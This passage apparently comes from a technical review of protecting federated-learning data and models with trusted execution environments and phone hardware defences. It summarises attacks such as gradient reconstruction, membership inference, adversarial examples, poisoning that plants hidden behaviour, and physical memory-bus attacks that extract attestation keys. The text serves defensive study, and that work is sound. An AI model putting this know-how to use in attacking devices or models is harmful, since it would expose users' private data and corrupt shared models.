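| Property inference | 2 to 5 in every round | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.85 | 266% | 1.84 MB |
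| Property inference | Two at a time, rotating | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.78 | 58% | Up to 1.69 MB |

The researchers measured the overhead on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small single-board computer, where an unprotected round took 2.2 seconds. The largest overheads would probably matter less in longer rounds. When GradSec shielded layer 5, it spent 4.7 seconds reserving secure memory before training, and the training took only about 1% longer. If a client reserves the memory once per round, the same delay would add less than 4% to a round of two to three minutes, the length of Google's rounds.

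### How much partial shielding hides

With an AUC of 0.85, the attack is still effective, since it would score a record from the training data above one from outside it 85% of the time. Ait Messaoud and colleagues treat 0.5 as the AUC of an ineffective attack, yet they list layer 5 as sufficient protection for LeNet-5 against membership inference. Shielding the last four of the five layers lowered the AUC by only about another 5%. The rotating window did better than fixed layers against property inference, but 0.78 still lets the attacker make a useful guess.

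The defence worked better against membership inference on AlexNet, a larger image classifier. Hiding its last three layers reduced the attack's AUC from 0.79 to 0.59. Hiding only the first of those three reduced it to 0.56, but this assumes the attacker would use the other two. An attacker could presumably use the earlier layers instead and reach 0.59. The reconstruction test on AlexNet is less informative, because the attack could not produce a clear image even with no layers hidden.

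All of these scores come from a simulation, not an attack on a running TEE. Ait Messaoud and colleagues collected gradients and deleted the columns that belonged to shielded layers, since malware in the normal world could not read them. For property inference, they filled the gaps in the attack's training data with average values. This is a reasonable test of what a perfect TEE would hide, but it leaves out anything an attacker could learn from the values that pass between shielded and unshielded layers.

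The researchers also selected the rotation schedule that worked best against one kind of attack program, a random forest. They tested it on gradients they had not used to choose it, but another kind of attack might still do better against it.

Shielding a few layers would probably protect text even less. In the partial-gradient experiments on BERT, the gradient of one layer out of 12 was enough to recover much of a sentence, so an attacker could use the unshielded layers. GradSec's tests covered only two image classifiers, leaving text and voice models for future work.

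TEESlice provides the strongest evidence against partial shielding, although it concerns finished models, not gradients. Developers commonly fine-tune a public model on private data. Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker could download the same kind of public model to help make up for whatever the TEE hides.

They reviewed partial-shielding designs from 2018 to 2023 and sorted them into five types, which hide the last layers (as DarkneTZ does), the first layers, the middle layers, the largest weights or the non-linear operations. They then built and attacked a representative of each type. Their baseline was a model that ran entirely inside a TEE and returned only its answers.

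| Attack | Accuracy against the five partial shields, relative to the baseline | Accuracy with no shield, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | 3.85 to 4.56 times | 4.57 times |
| Membership inference | 1.16 to 1.36 times | 1.37 times |

The weakest design gave almost no protection, and even the best one did little to stop an attacker from copying the model. Adjusting the designs did not solve the problem, because the right amount of shielding differed for each model and dataset. Li and colleagues concluded that the designs split the model too late. By the time a developer chooses which weights to hide, fine-tuning may already have spread private information through all of them.

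TEESlice reverses the order by separating the private parts of the model from the public ones before training. It keeps a public model unchanged as the backbone, adds small private "slices", and trains only the slices on private data. The backbone can run on the GPU because it is already public, while the slices run in the TEE. Li and colleagues report that this is as secure as shielding the whole model, with a tenth of the computation of the other partial designs and no loss of accuracy. They also adapted it to large language models, using small add-ons similar to the adapter Geyko and colleagues trained.

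TEESlice protects a model in use on someone's device and does not cover federated training, but a federated project could adopt the same split. It would send clients a public base model and have them train a small private part in the TEE. An attacker who read the base model in ordinary memory would learn nothing new.

### Training every layer inside

PPFL, a later project that Mo also led, protects each layer while it trains. Ordinary training needs the whole model in memory, but PPFL trains one layer at a time, a method that earlier researchers had developed for ordinary machine learning.

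The server encrypts the first layer so that only the clients' TEEs can read it. Each client attaches a small classifier to the layer, so that the layer has a prediction to learn from, and trains the two together in secure memory. The client's TEE then encrypts the results for a TEE on the server, which averages them across clients. Once the layer stops improving, the server releases it, and the clients keep it frozen in ordinary memory while they train the next one. The final layer can stay in the TEE permanently, because it reveals the most about whether a record was in the training data.

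The researchers ran three attacks on two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG9, with the following results.

| Attack | Measure | Ordinary federated learning (AlexNet, VGG9) | PPFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Error in the recovered image; higher is safer | 0.017, 0.008 | About 1.3, pure noise |
| Property inference | AUC | 0.93, 0.86 | About 0.5 |
| Membership inference | Precision; 0.5 is guessing | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.51 |

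These results are much better than GradSec's, but they also come from a simulation on a GPU cluster. The outcome for the first two attacks follows almost directly from the design, because both need gradients or partially trained versions of the model, and the simulated attacker had neither.

On a HiKey board, PPFL used up to 15% more processor time, 18% more memory and 21% more energy than layer-by-layer training outside a TEE. These figures exclude the overhead of layer-by-layer training itself.

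That overhead arises because a client has to run every batch through the earlier layers again to train each new one. Suppose that a forward or backward pass through any layer, or through the classifier, takes one unit of computation. Ordinary training of a model with three layers and a classifier then takes 8 units per batch. In PPFL, training the first layer takes 4 units, the second 5 and the third 6, or 15 in total. The gap widens as models get deeper.

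The measured delays were larger than this estimate for all three models. The table compares one round of ordinary training with one PPFL round for every layer.

| Model | Ordinary training | PPFL, all layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 45 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes | 2.4 |
| AlexNet | 63 minutes | 3 hours 59 minutes | 3.8 |
| VGG9 | 48 minutes | 6 hours 5 minutes | 7.6 |

Mo and colleagues describe the delay as threefold or more, which slightly overstates it for LeNet and understates it for VGG9. The absolute times are long partly because they used a batch size of one so that the largest layers would fit. For most layers, training one layer in a round took about as long as an ordinary round or somewhat longer, so a phone could still take part by training one layer while other phones trained the rest.

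A project may not need to train every layer. With PPFL, AlexNet took 97 rounds to match the accuracy it reached in 150 rounds of ordinary training, because the first layers and their classifiers already performed well. But that accuracy was only 68.5%, and the researchers did not try to get the best possible accuracy from either method. VGG9 did badly when each client had only two of the ten kinds of image, which is closer to how data vary between real users. Its accuracy rose to about 55% after the second layer, then fell to 38% as PPFL added more layers.

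Training layers in pairs cut the number of rounds by almost half or more, but raised the memory overhead to as much as 33%. In another variant, the researchers froze the early layers of a public model and trained only the last layers in the TEE, much as a federated version of TEESlice might. This added less than 7% to processor time and about 1% to memory use. They had to shrink the layers of one public model, VGG16, to make it fit.

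Institutions can train inside a TEE more easily because their computers can have a larger secure memory. *FLATEE* (Mondal, More and colleagues, 2021) proposes that clients train the whole model inside Intel's SGX, the TEE on some PC and server processors. The server publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the agreed model, and each client's TEE sends a signed measurement of the code it is running. After training, the client adds noise for differential privacy and encrypts the result for the server's TEE.

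FLATEE is a short design paper, and its developers left the full implementation and a comparison of overhead for later. They also assumed an ideal TEE that no attack on the processor can breach. Mo and colleagues mention that SGX has a fixed secure area of 128 MB. SGX was also unlikely to reach phones, since Ait Messaoud and colleagues expected Intel to offer it only on servers. Newer TEEs such as Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect entire virtual machines, which might remove the need to divide a model, but none of these prototypes uses them.

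### Where the training examples are

DarkneTZ, GradSec and PPFL usually handle training examples in the normal world, which is the most important detail for someone whose phone has memory-scraping malware.

| Prototype | In the TEE | In ordinary memory during training |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layers | Examples and the early layers |
| PPFL | The layer in training and its classifier | Examples and all finished layers |
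| GradSec | Chosen or rotating layers | Examples, unless layer 1 is shielded, and all unshielded layers |
| FLATEE (design only) | The whole of training | Nothing, in principle |

In PPFL, the normal world runs each batch of images through the frozen layers and passes the result to the secure world. Malware could therefore copy the images without needing a gradient. PPFL does not aim to prevent this, because its client-side attacker is the phone's own user, who already has the images. Against malware that spies on the user, PPFL hides the gradients but leaves the images, which are more valuable, exposed.

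GradSec has the same weakness, although Ait Messaoud and colleagues had this kind of malware in mind. They propose keeping the training examples in TrustZone's encrypted storage between rounds, which would stop malware from copying the files. But during training, the setting they recommend for defending against reconstruction shields only layer 2, so layer 1 runs in the normal world and takes the original images as input. The rotating version shields layer 1 in only a fifth of rounds.

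Designers could fix this by putting the first layers in the TEE and loading the examples into it directly from encrypted storage. Mo and colleagues suggest hiding only the first layers for clients who mainly want to protect their own data. This might suit image models, since their early layers usually have few weights, but the activations of those layers take up a lot of memory and would force the client to use small batches. Activations that leave the TEE could also reveal something about the images.

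The training examples would still pass through ordinary memory on their way into encrypted storage, unless a sensor fed the TEE directly. The DarkneTZ paper notes that TrustZone can place a camera or microphone under the secure world's control, but none of the three working prototypes includes such a path for training data.

### Stopping clients from crafting misleading inputs

An attacker who reads a model from a client's memory may want to fool the model rather than learn about its training data. Queyrut and colleagues describe a client that copies the shared model from its own RAM and uses it to design stickers that make vehicles relying on the same model misread road signs. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and the changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice.

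To design one, an attacker needs a different gradient from the one that training uses. It shows how the loss changes with the input x, not with the weights. If u is the output of the first layer, the chain rule gives:

dL/dx = (∂u/∂x)ᵀ · dL/du

The first factor depends only on the first layer, and the second depends on the later layers. Pelta, a prototype by Queyrut and colleagues, hides the first factor by keeping the model's first few operations in the TEE. Hiding a middle layer would not work, because the device would still have to pass correct gradients back to the earlier layers, where the attacker could read them.

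Pelta would shield only 1.34% of ViT-L/16, a large image classifier, and would need about 15 MB of secure memory, which would just fit on the HiKey board. A smaller version, ViT-B/16, would need about 12 MB, and two image models of an older kind would need well under 1 MB each.

Queyrut and colleagues tested Pelta on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, all of which the models had classified correctly before the attack. Without a shield, the strongest attack on single models fooled every model on every image. With Pelta, ViT-L/16 still classified 90.6% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. ResNet-56 and BiT-M-R101x3, which are older kinds of image model, both scored about 57%. The researchers suggest shielding more of these models.

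The tests again simulated the shield by withholding values from the attacker, and the researchers did not measure how much the shield would slow the device. Their attacker was also fairly weak, because it replaced the hidden factor with a random substitute, on the assumption that an attacker would know nothing about the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that many models share early layers with public ones, which would give an attacker a better starting point. TEESlice's results suggest that this gap is serious unless developers train the first layers themselves. Pelta also does not protect against attackers who try many inputs and observe the outputs.

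### Proving that training ran correctly

A server that sends secret weights to a TEE has to know that the TEE is genuine. TrustZone has no built-in remote attestation, according to Ait Messaoud and colleagues, so a designer has to add it with software or a separate chip. GradSec's design includes an attestation check and has the server choose only clients with a TEE. PPFL assumes that the server and clients have already established trust, and its prototype uses encryption keys that the researchers wrote into the TEEs by hand.

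More recent prototypes use the TEE to check the training instead of hiding it. They defend against poisoning, in which a compromised client sends a false update to damage the shared model or plant a hidden behavior in it. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system that trains in ordinary memory and keeps a log in the TEE. The log records which steps the training program took and how it used important values, such as the weights and gradients. At the end of the round, the TEE signs the log along with a number that the server issued for that round, so a client cannot reuse an old report. The server accepts the update only if the log matches the expected training process.

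On a Raspberry Pi 5, Sentinel added between 9% and 20% to training time and less than 1% to memory use, and the server could check a report in a few milliseconds. In tests with 100 simulated clients, it reduced the success of targeted poisoning to zero. The best of the established defenses that look for unusual updates still let through as many as half of the attacks in some tests. The researchers designed these attacks to divert the training program or replace its results, which is what the log records, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

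Sentinel offers no secrecy. Malware that reads the examples and gradients but changes nothing would leave the log looking normal. Sentinel also trusts the privileged code that manages the device's memory, whereas DarkneTZ and GradSec assume a fully compromised operating system.

*Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) presents SLAPP, a system for the small processors in sensors and smart-home devices. It assumes that an attacker can change any software outside the secure world. SLAPP produces a proof that the device collected its readings with the right program and then trained on those same readings, without revealing the readings to the server. The secure code is the same whatever training program the device runs, which suggests that the program and its data stay outside the secure world. The proof can show the server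 that the readings were not altered, but it cannot rule out that someone copied them.

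## Protections built into phones and computers, and how they have held up

The prototypes rely on protections that chip makers and operating system developers already ship, and malware on an ordinary phone has to get past some of them too. Each protection targets a different attacker, so a device can resist malicious apps well and still expose secrets to someone who opens the case.

| Protection | Attacker it targets | Where it exists in 2026 | Use in machine learning |
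|---|---|---|---|
| App sandbox | Another app on the device | Android phones and iPhones | Separates apps that run or train models from other apps |
| Memory tagging | Software trying to take over an app or the kernel | iPhones with an A19 chip or later, Macs with an M5 or later, and some Android phones as an option | No specific use, but it guards the kernel on which every app depends |
| Protected virtual machine or enclave | A compromised operating system | Some Android phones, Copilot+ PCs and many servers | Microsoft's Recall, and an enclave that Google has announced for AI on Android |
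| Memory encryption | Someone who can tap or remove the memory chips | Many Intel and AMD machines, especially servers | Servers that process private data in protected virtual machines |
| Device attestation | An altered device that tries to join a system | Most phones, and servers with a TEE | Google's 2019 federated learning system |

### Keeping apps apart

Android developers can tighten the ordinary sandbox by moving risky code into an isolated process, which has its own identity and almost none of the app's permissions. If a malicious input takes over that code, the attacker gains little else. For a federated client, this mostly protects the rest of the phone from the training program, but it does not hide the training data from the kernel.

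iPhones also restrict which programs can run at all. According to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, its phones run only signed and trusted code, whereas a Mac can run any code. A memory scraper like those on payment terminals would therefore be easier to start on a Mac than on an iPhone.

The phone malware in the field reports mostly got around the sandbox without breaking it. RatHat persuades users to grant it permissions, and Keenadu is already in the firmware when apps start. A more recent campaign attacked phones through their browsers. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) summarizes a November report in which the security company Sekoia found that attackers had compromised or cloned several high-profile websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria. For a week, the attackers also controlled the code of a Ukrainian analytics service that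 thousands of sites load.

A script on these sites identified each visitor's phone, and a server delivered a matching attack that required no user action. On Android, the attack took Chrome data and Wi-Fi passwords. On iPhones, it took either browser cookies or full device data, so in some cases it must have escaped the sandbox. Sekoia attributed the campaign, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a group that experts widely link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

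"Full device data" could include an app's store of training examples. But the malware did not stay on the phone, so it probably would not have been running during training, which usually happens when nobody is browsing. The Android attack also used a flaw in the driver for Qualcomm's Adreno graphics chip. Apps need that driver to draw on the screen or run a model on the GPU, so Android cannot simply block their access to it.

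### Making the kernel harder to take over

Software usually needs control of the kernel to read every app's memory, and a memory bug is a common way to get it. Much system software is written in languages that let a program write past the end of a block of memory, or keep using a block after giving it back. An attacker can sometimes exploit these bugs to change data that the kernel relies on. Calif, a small security company, calls them the most common class of vulnerability everywhere.

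In 2019 Arm published the Memory Tagging Extension, a hardware check for memory-safety bugs. It gives each block of memory a secret tag and puts the same tag in the pointer, the stored address a program uses to reach the block. The processor compares the two tags whenever the program uses the pointer, and a mismatch crashes the program.

If one block of memory has tag 5 and the next has tag 9, the processor stops a program that runs past the end of the first block, because its pointer still has tag 5. The system also picks a new tag when it reuses a block, so an old pointer to that block no longer works.

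Arm's tags have four bits, so an attacker has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly once and a 1 in 256 chance of doing so twice in a row. A wrong guess causes a crash that the system logs. Attackers do much better if they can learn the tags without causing a crash. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, outside researchers did this on Google's Pixel phones with two side-channel attacks, StickyTags and TikTag, and got past tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Malware could do the same, because these attacks only require running code on the phone.

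Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025, is an attempt to close such gaps. It places different types of data on separate pages of memory, which are 16 KB each on iOS, so that a bug involving one type cannot easily reach another. Tags protect smaller blocks within a group of the same type. The processor always reports a tag mismatch immediately, whereas Arm's original design also allowed delayed reports, which would give attackers a short time to act. Apple also designed its chips so that tag values cannot affect the timing of speculative execution, in which processors save time by running instructions before knowing whether they are needed.

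MIE covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Developers can turn on the same tag checking in their own apps, so an app that trains a model could use it. In most models, the weights, activations and gradients each fill many memory pages, so their protection would presumably depend more on the separation by type than on tags.

Google has offered memory tagging on Android to people who join its program for high-risk users. Apple argues that the Android version is less effective than its own because Google has not integrated it as deeply with the operating system. Apple has an interest in that comparison, but the Pixel attacks support it.

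Apple's own attack team tested Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild real attacks from earlier years, then tried to exploit the newer bugs that seemed most likely to get past MIE. It could not get any of the old attacks working again, even after swapping in new bugs. Some bugs can still be exploited, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block of memory, but Apple says they are rare and seldom enough for a complete attack.

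Outsiders got past MIE within months of its release. Calif's researchers found two bugs in macOS on April 25, 2026, and by May 1 had a working attack on an M5 Mac with MIE protecting the kernel. The attack gives an ordinary user account root rights. Calif says it was the first public attack of its kind on a Mac with MIE. Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past MIE also took human experts.

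The attack is "data-only", meaning it changes data the kernel uses without making the kernel run foreign code. Several of Apple's older protections lock the kernel's code or check a signature on pointers to code, and a data-only attack can avoid much of that protection. It also starts with only the access that ordinary Mac malware would already have. Root rights do not always give access to every program's memory on a Mac, but an attacker who can corrupt kernel memory is close to having that access.

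Calif took its report to Apple in person and withheld the technical details until Apple could fix the bugs. An Apple advisory for macOS Tahoe, posted to the security mailing list Full Disclosure, credits Calif, Anthropic's Claude and Anthropic Research with finding a kernel bug. Apple described the bug's effect as an unexpected shutdown, so it is unclear whether it was part of this attack. The advisory also lists a different bug that might have let a local user read kernel memory.

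In October 2026, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of Apple's new iPhone Duo on the day the phone went on sale, according to AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026). A jailbreak removes iOS restrictions to gain higher privileges. The phone was running iOS 27.1, and Apple was closing the flaws in iOS 27.2. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* describes the jailbreak as bypassing Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE).

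The evidence for Calif's next demonstration is weaker. On November 3, Calif posted a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's hardened setting for people at high risk. The attack starts with a malicious PDF that the user accepts over AirDrop. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reports that the jailbreak remained after an update to iOS 27.2. By November 8, Calif had released no technical details, and Apple had not publicly responded. Such a video is easy to fake, as one Apple news site pointed out, but Calif's earlier work makes the claim more believable.

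If the jailbreak did survive the update, that is the most important detail for federated learning, because a phone could run the newest version of iOS and still be under an attacker's control.

MIE has still made attacks harder. Elcomsoft sells tools that copy data from phones for investigators. Its *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* reports that the company's low-level method, which needs an exploit to escape the sandbox, worked on older iPhones but not on those with the A19 chip. Calif's demonstrations show that skilled researchers can get past MIE, perhaps quickly with a strong AI model, but there appear to be no public reports of criminals doing so.

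Memory tagging would not have stopped most of the malware in the field reports, because neither Keenadu nor the accessibility trojans need a memory bug on the victim's phone.

### Keeping data from a compromised kernel

A protected virtual machine is a small, separate operating system whose memory the phone's main kernel cannot read. A hypervisor, which runs with higher privileges than the kernel, enforces this by controlling which physical memory each system can reach. The kernel can still stop the virtual machine or deny it processor time. Android has had such a hypervisor, protected KVM, since 2022, though not on every phone.

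Protected virtual machines could remove the memory limit that shaped the TrustZone prototypes, because a virtual machine can use the phone's ordinary RAM instead of a few megabytes set aside by the manufacturer. Google's 2026 announcement of an enclave for on-device AI is the clearest sign that a vendor wants to protect models and personal data from a compromised Android system. There appears to be no public example of a phone doing federated training inside a protected virtual machine, and training there would be slow unless the virtual machine could use the phone's GPU or AI chip securely.

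Apple protects a narrower set of things from a compromised kernel. Page tables record which memory each program can reach, and an attacker who can rewrite them can remove the barriers between programs. On iPhones with an A15 chip or later and Macs with an M2 or later, the Secure Page Table Monitor controls changes to the page tables. It has more privileges than the kernel and does not depend on the kernel being secure, so an attacker who can write to the kernel's memory should still be unable to alter them.

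Apple's monitor makes it harder to turn a kernel bug into full control of the device. But Apple describes it as protecting page tables and trusted code, and does not say that it hides an app's data from the kernel. If the kernel can already read a training program's memory, an attacker who controls the kernel would not need to change the page tables.

TrustZone keeps protected memory from the kernel, but flaws in the software on the secure side have let attackers in. In 2022, researchers at Tel Aviv University showed that malware with control of Android could recover keys that a TrustZone program was protecting on several generations of Samsung Galaxy phones, though Samsung had already issued fixes. Such flaws matter to GradSec, PPFL and similar designs because their training code would run in the same secure world as the phone maker's programs and would add more code that could contain flaws.

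Software alone has caused a similar failure in servers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on EPYC Milan, an older line of AMD server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the secret from which the chip derives the keys for its attestation reports. With that secret, an attacker could presumably sign a report that makes an unprotected or outdated server look safe. The attacker would probably need administrator rights on the server first, but the studies of leakage from clients already assume that much access.

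### Memory encryption and physical attacks

Isolation by a hypervisor does not protect data that has left the processor. *YAVIN* (2026), which presents a design for processing data inside memory chips, explains that anyone with access to the hardware may be able to tap the connection between the processor and the memory, or recover data from the memory chips themselves. It lists encryption as the common remedy. Intel and AMD processors can encrypt everything they send to memory, and AMD's SEV gives each virtual machine its own key.

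In 2025 researchers published three practical attacks on this encryption in servers. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | What it does | Protections affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, which gives the attacker access to protected memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Under $50 |
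| WireTap | Observes encrypted data and recovers the key that SGX uses for attestation | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Does the same with newer DDR5 memory, and recovers other keys from protected programs | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that KU Leuven says needs only limited physical access to a server's motherboard. It bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD had released for BadRAM, a similar attack by the same team. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the WireTap researchers could build their interposer from second-hand electronics. The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap mostly breaks the secrecy of data, while Battering RAM mostly breaks its integrity.

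All three exploit the same weakness. The processors use deterministic encryption, in which the result depends only on the key, the address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical. Someone who watches the memory can therefore tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out what it is if there are only a few possibilities. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this by encrypting each write with an added value that changed every time, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

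*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up that protection to raise encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The change made room for training large models inside a TEE, but it also made the TEE easier to attack physically. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

Malware alone cannot carry out these attacks, because someone has to install the interposer. Chuang and colleagues also needed control of the server's operating system, which they modified to direct the target data to the memory module they were watching. The most likely attackers are therefore the server's owner, its staff or someone who has stolen it.

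Intel and AMD say that attackers with direct access to the hardware are outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel (2025) pointed out that the WireTap and Battering RAM teams both assumed such access, and it took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) after the third attack. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigations.

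Their position is reasonable for a cloud data center with guards and locked rooms. In federated learning, whether it is reasonable depends on whom the TEE protects. If a hospital uses one to keep intruders away from its patients' scans, these attacks add little risk because the hospital controls its own building. But a project may also want TEEs to hide the shared model from the hospitals themselves, which makes each hospital a potential attacker with all the physical access it needs. The same applies to competing chip makers that train a model together.

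None of these studies included an attack on a phone. The interposer equipment would not fit, because phones have no memory slots and their memory is usually soldered on top of the processor. But TrustZone does not by itself encrypt memory, so a specialist who reached the memory connections might be able to read the data.

### Checking that a device is genuine

A server that uses remote attestation can refuse any device whose signed report is missing or shows altered software. Google's 2019 system did this to keep out fake phones. The key that signs the report stays in protected hardware.

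A clean attestation report is limited evidence that nobody is reading the device's memory. It generally describes the software the device started with, so malware that later takes over the running kernel may leave no trace in it. Firmware malware could also pass if the manufacturer unknowingly signed the infected version. Sentinel, which records each training step, catches more kinds of tampering. Zhang and colleagues say it does not directly defend against physical attacks, but they add that odd patterns in the record may help reveal them.

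The physical attacks weaken attestation further. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel server that attestation rated as fully up to date, and could use it to sign reports for machines with no protection. They also passed off the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own. If a federated project releases its model only to attested clients, a participant with such a key could presumably receive the model on an unprotected machine and read it there.

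Organizations that rely on TEEs are responding by checking where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a server is in a secure cloud facility, and that others plan to accept only specific processors in known locations. A list of approved processors might suit a group of hospitals, because the members know each other, but it would not stop a member from tampering with its own approved machine, and it would not help with phones, whose owners carry them everywhere.

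### New phones and old ones

Most of the best protections exist only on recent devices. The table shows how four of them vary across the main iPhone models as of late October 2026, when Apple released iOS 27.2. The iPhone XS to 12 also have an earlier form of page-table monitor.

| iPhone | Newest iOS available | MIE | Secure Page Table Monitor | Free of the 2026 boot flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
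| XS, XS Max, XR | 18.7.11 | No | No | No |
| 11 | 27.2 | No | No | No |
| 12 | 27.2 | No | No | Yes |
| 13 to 16 | 27.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 17, Air and later | 27.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The boot flaw is in code that Apple builds permanently into the A12 and A13 chips, so no update can remove it, and even a fully updated iPhone 11 is vulnerable. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) reports that the research group Paradigm Shift published an exploit for the flaw in June. Attacks on this part of a phone generally require a cable and a restart. The restart would end any training in progress, so the flaw is a greater risk to stored examples on a stolen phone than to gradients.

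For remote attacks, missing updates matter more than the age of the chip. According to Sekoia, vendors had fixed every flaw used in the campaign it described before the campaign began, and phones with the latest software were safe. The attackers targeted iOS 16.7, iOS 18.5 and versions of Chrome for Android that lacked a fix from March 2026. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* reports that Apple's security notes for three iOS 16.7 updates do not list one of the two flaws used to attack that version, so some owners of older iPhones who installed every update may not have had a complete fix.

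The attackers who use such flaws are changing too. Apple wrote in 2025 that the only system-level attacks it saw on iPhones came from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars to develop and targets very few people. By November 2026 criminals were using similar tools on ordinary users, according to AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026). In the security report behind that article, criminal attacks accounted for most detections. People who steal data for money are therefore more likely to be able to reach the memory of an outdated iPhone.

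Apple has tried to deliver fixes faster. Since iOS 26.1 it has been able to send small security updates for parts such as the Safari browser without a full system update, according to Elcomsoft. Android owners depend on more companies for fixes. Google says that update schedules vary by device, manufacturer and mobile carrier, and that older devices cannot always run newer versions of Android. On the cheapest phones, like those that came with Midnight Mimosa, the software may be malicious from the day of purchase.

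A federated learning operator could refuse phones that lack recent updates or strong attestation. That would keep many compromised clients out of training and spare their owners the added exposure. But the model would then learn mostly from people who can afford newer phones, and would probably work less well for everyone else.

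## Company reports on moving training to protected servers

An operator can also limit what malware finds on phones by moving training off the phones. Google has done this for Gboard. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a system that collects encrypted training examples from phones and computes the gradients in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Google's servers.

Google built the system to strengthen privacy, partly by letting outsiders check its guarantees, and to overcome the practical limits of training on phones. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) wrote that phones' limited memory and computing power had become the main obstacle to training larger models. They also proposed a new definition of federated learning. The 2019 definition required each client's raw data to stay where it was, but the new one requires only that clients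 have control over their data, over which programs may use it and over how well those programs anonymize the results. Google's new system would not meet the 2019 definition, because the raw data leaves the phone, although encrypted.

### From the phone to the server

The system depends on a key service, a program in server TEEs that creates the encryption keys and decides which other programs can decrypt the data. A phone first downloads a public key and an access policy, which lists the programs allowed to process the data. It checks that the key comes from an approved version of the key service running in a genuine TEE, and that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log. An independent non-profit runs the log, and nobody can edit it without detection. The phone then encrypts its examples, binds them to the policy and uploads them once, without waiting for other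 phones.

The encrypted examples stay in ordinary storage until Google has collected enough. A training program in one TEE then requests the decryption keys from the key service, which provides them only if the program matches the policy. The policy contains the program's full text and digital fingerprints of the software that runs it. The first TEE shares the work of computing gradients with other TEEs. Only results that the program has anonymized, such as a model trained with differential privacy, should leave the TEEs in readable form.

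Outsiders can read the published program and check that it adds the promised noise. They also need to know that Google cannot run it repeatedly, because averaging several noisy versions of a result would cancel some of the noise. The key service therefore records what each program has released. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and saves its progress after every round. If it fails in round 206, it can resume from its saved progress for rounds 200 to 205, but not from any earlier round.

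The keys also expire, for example after 30 days, and the key service then erases them. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the service relies on the operator's clock. Phones refuse to upload if the clock is badly wrong. But *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that an operator could keep data readable for longer by supplying old times after the upload. Phones therefore cannot verify that the data will expire on time.

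### Results from Gboard

Google compared the two systems by training a Japanese language model on each, with 3,000 rounds and 6,500 phones' data in each round.

| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gradients were computed | On phones | In server TEEs |
| Phones that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time | 38 days, including training | About six days to collect the data, before training |

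With the earlier system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 24% of them contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished because of interruptions such as the owner unplugging the phone. With the new system, phones had much less work to do, so they rarely failed to upload.

Google also tested an English model with its keyboard users, giving the new model and the existing one to 3.5 million devices each. People typed as fast with the new model and changed its suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

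The new model's privacy cost was about a third of the old one's, at 0.215 instead of 0.641. These figures are in zCDP, a form of differential privacy that makes it easy to add up the cost of many training rounds. A standard formula converts a zCDP cost, ρ, into a limit on ε:

ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit on ε does not hold. With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, the value Google used for earlier Gboard models, ε is at most about 4.7 for the new model and at most about 8.3 for the old one. By this measure, the privacy improvement is somewhat less than a factor of two.

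The gain comes from better scheduling. Because the server has all the examples before training starts, it can use each phone's data equally often and at widely spaced intervals. In another comparison of English models over 5,000 rounds, the new system used any one phone's data at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The earlier system used it up to eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart, and would have needed 1.8 times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

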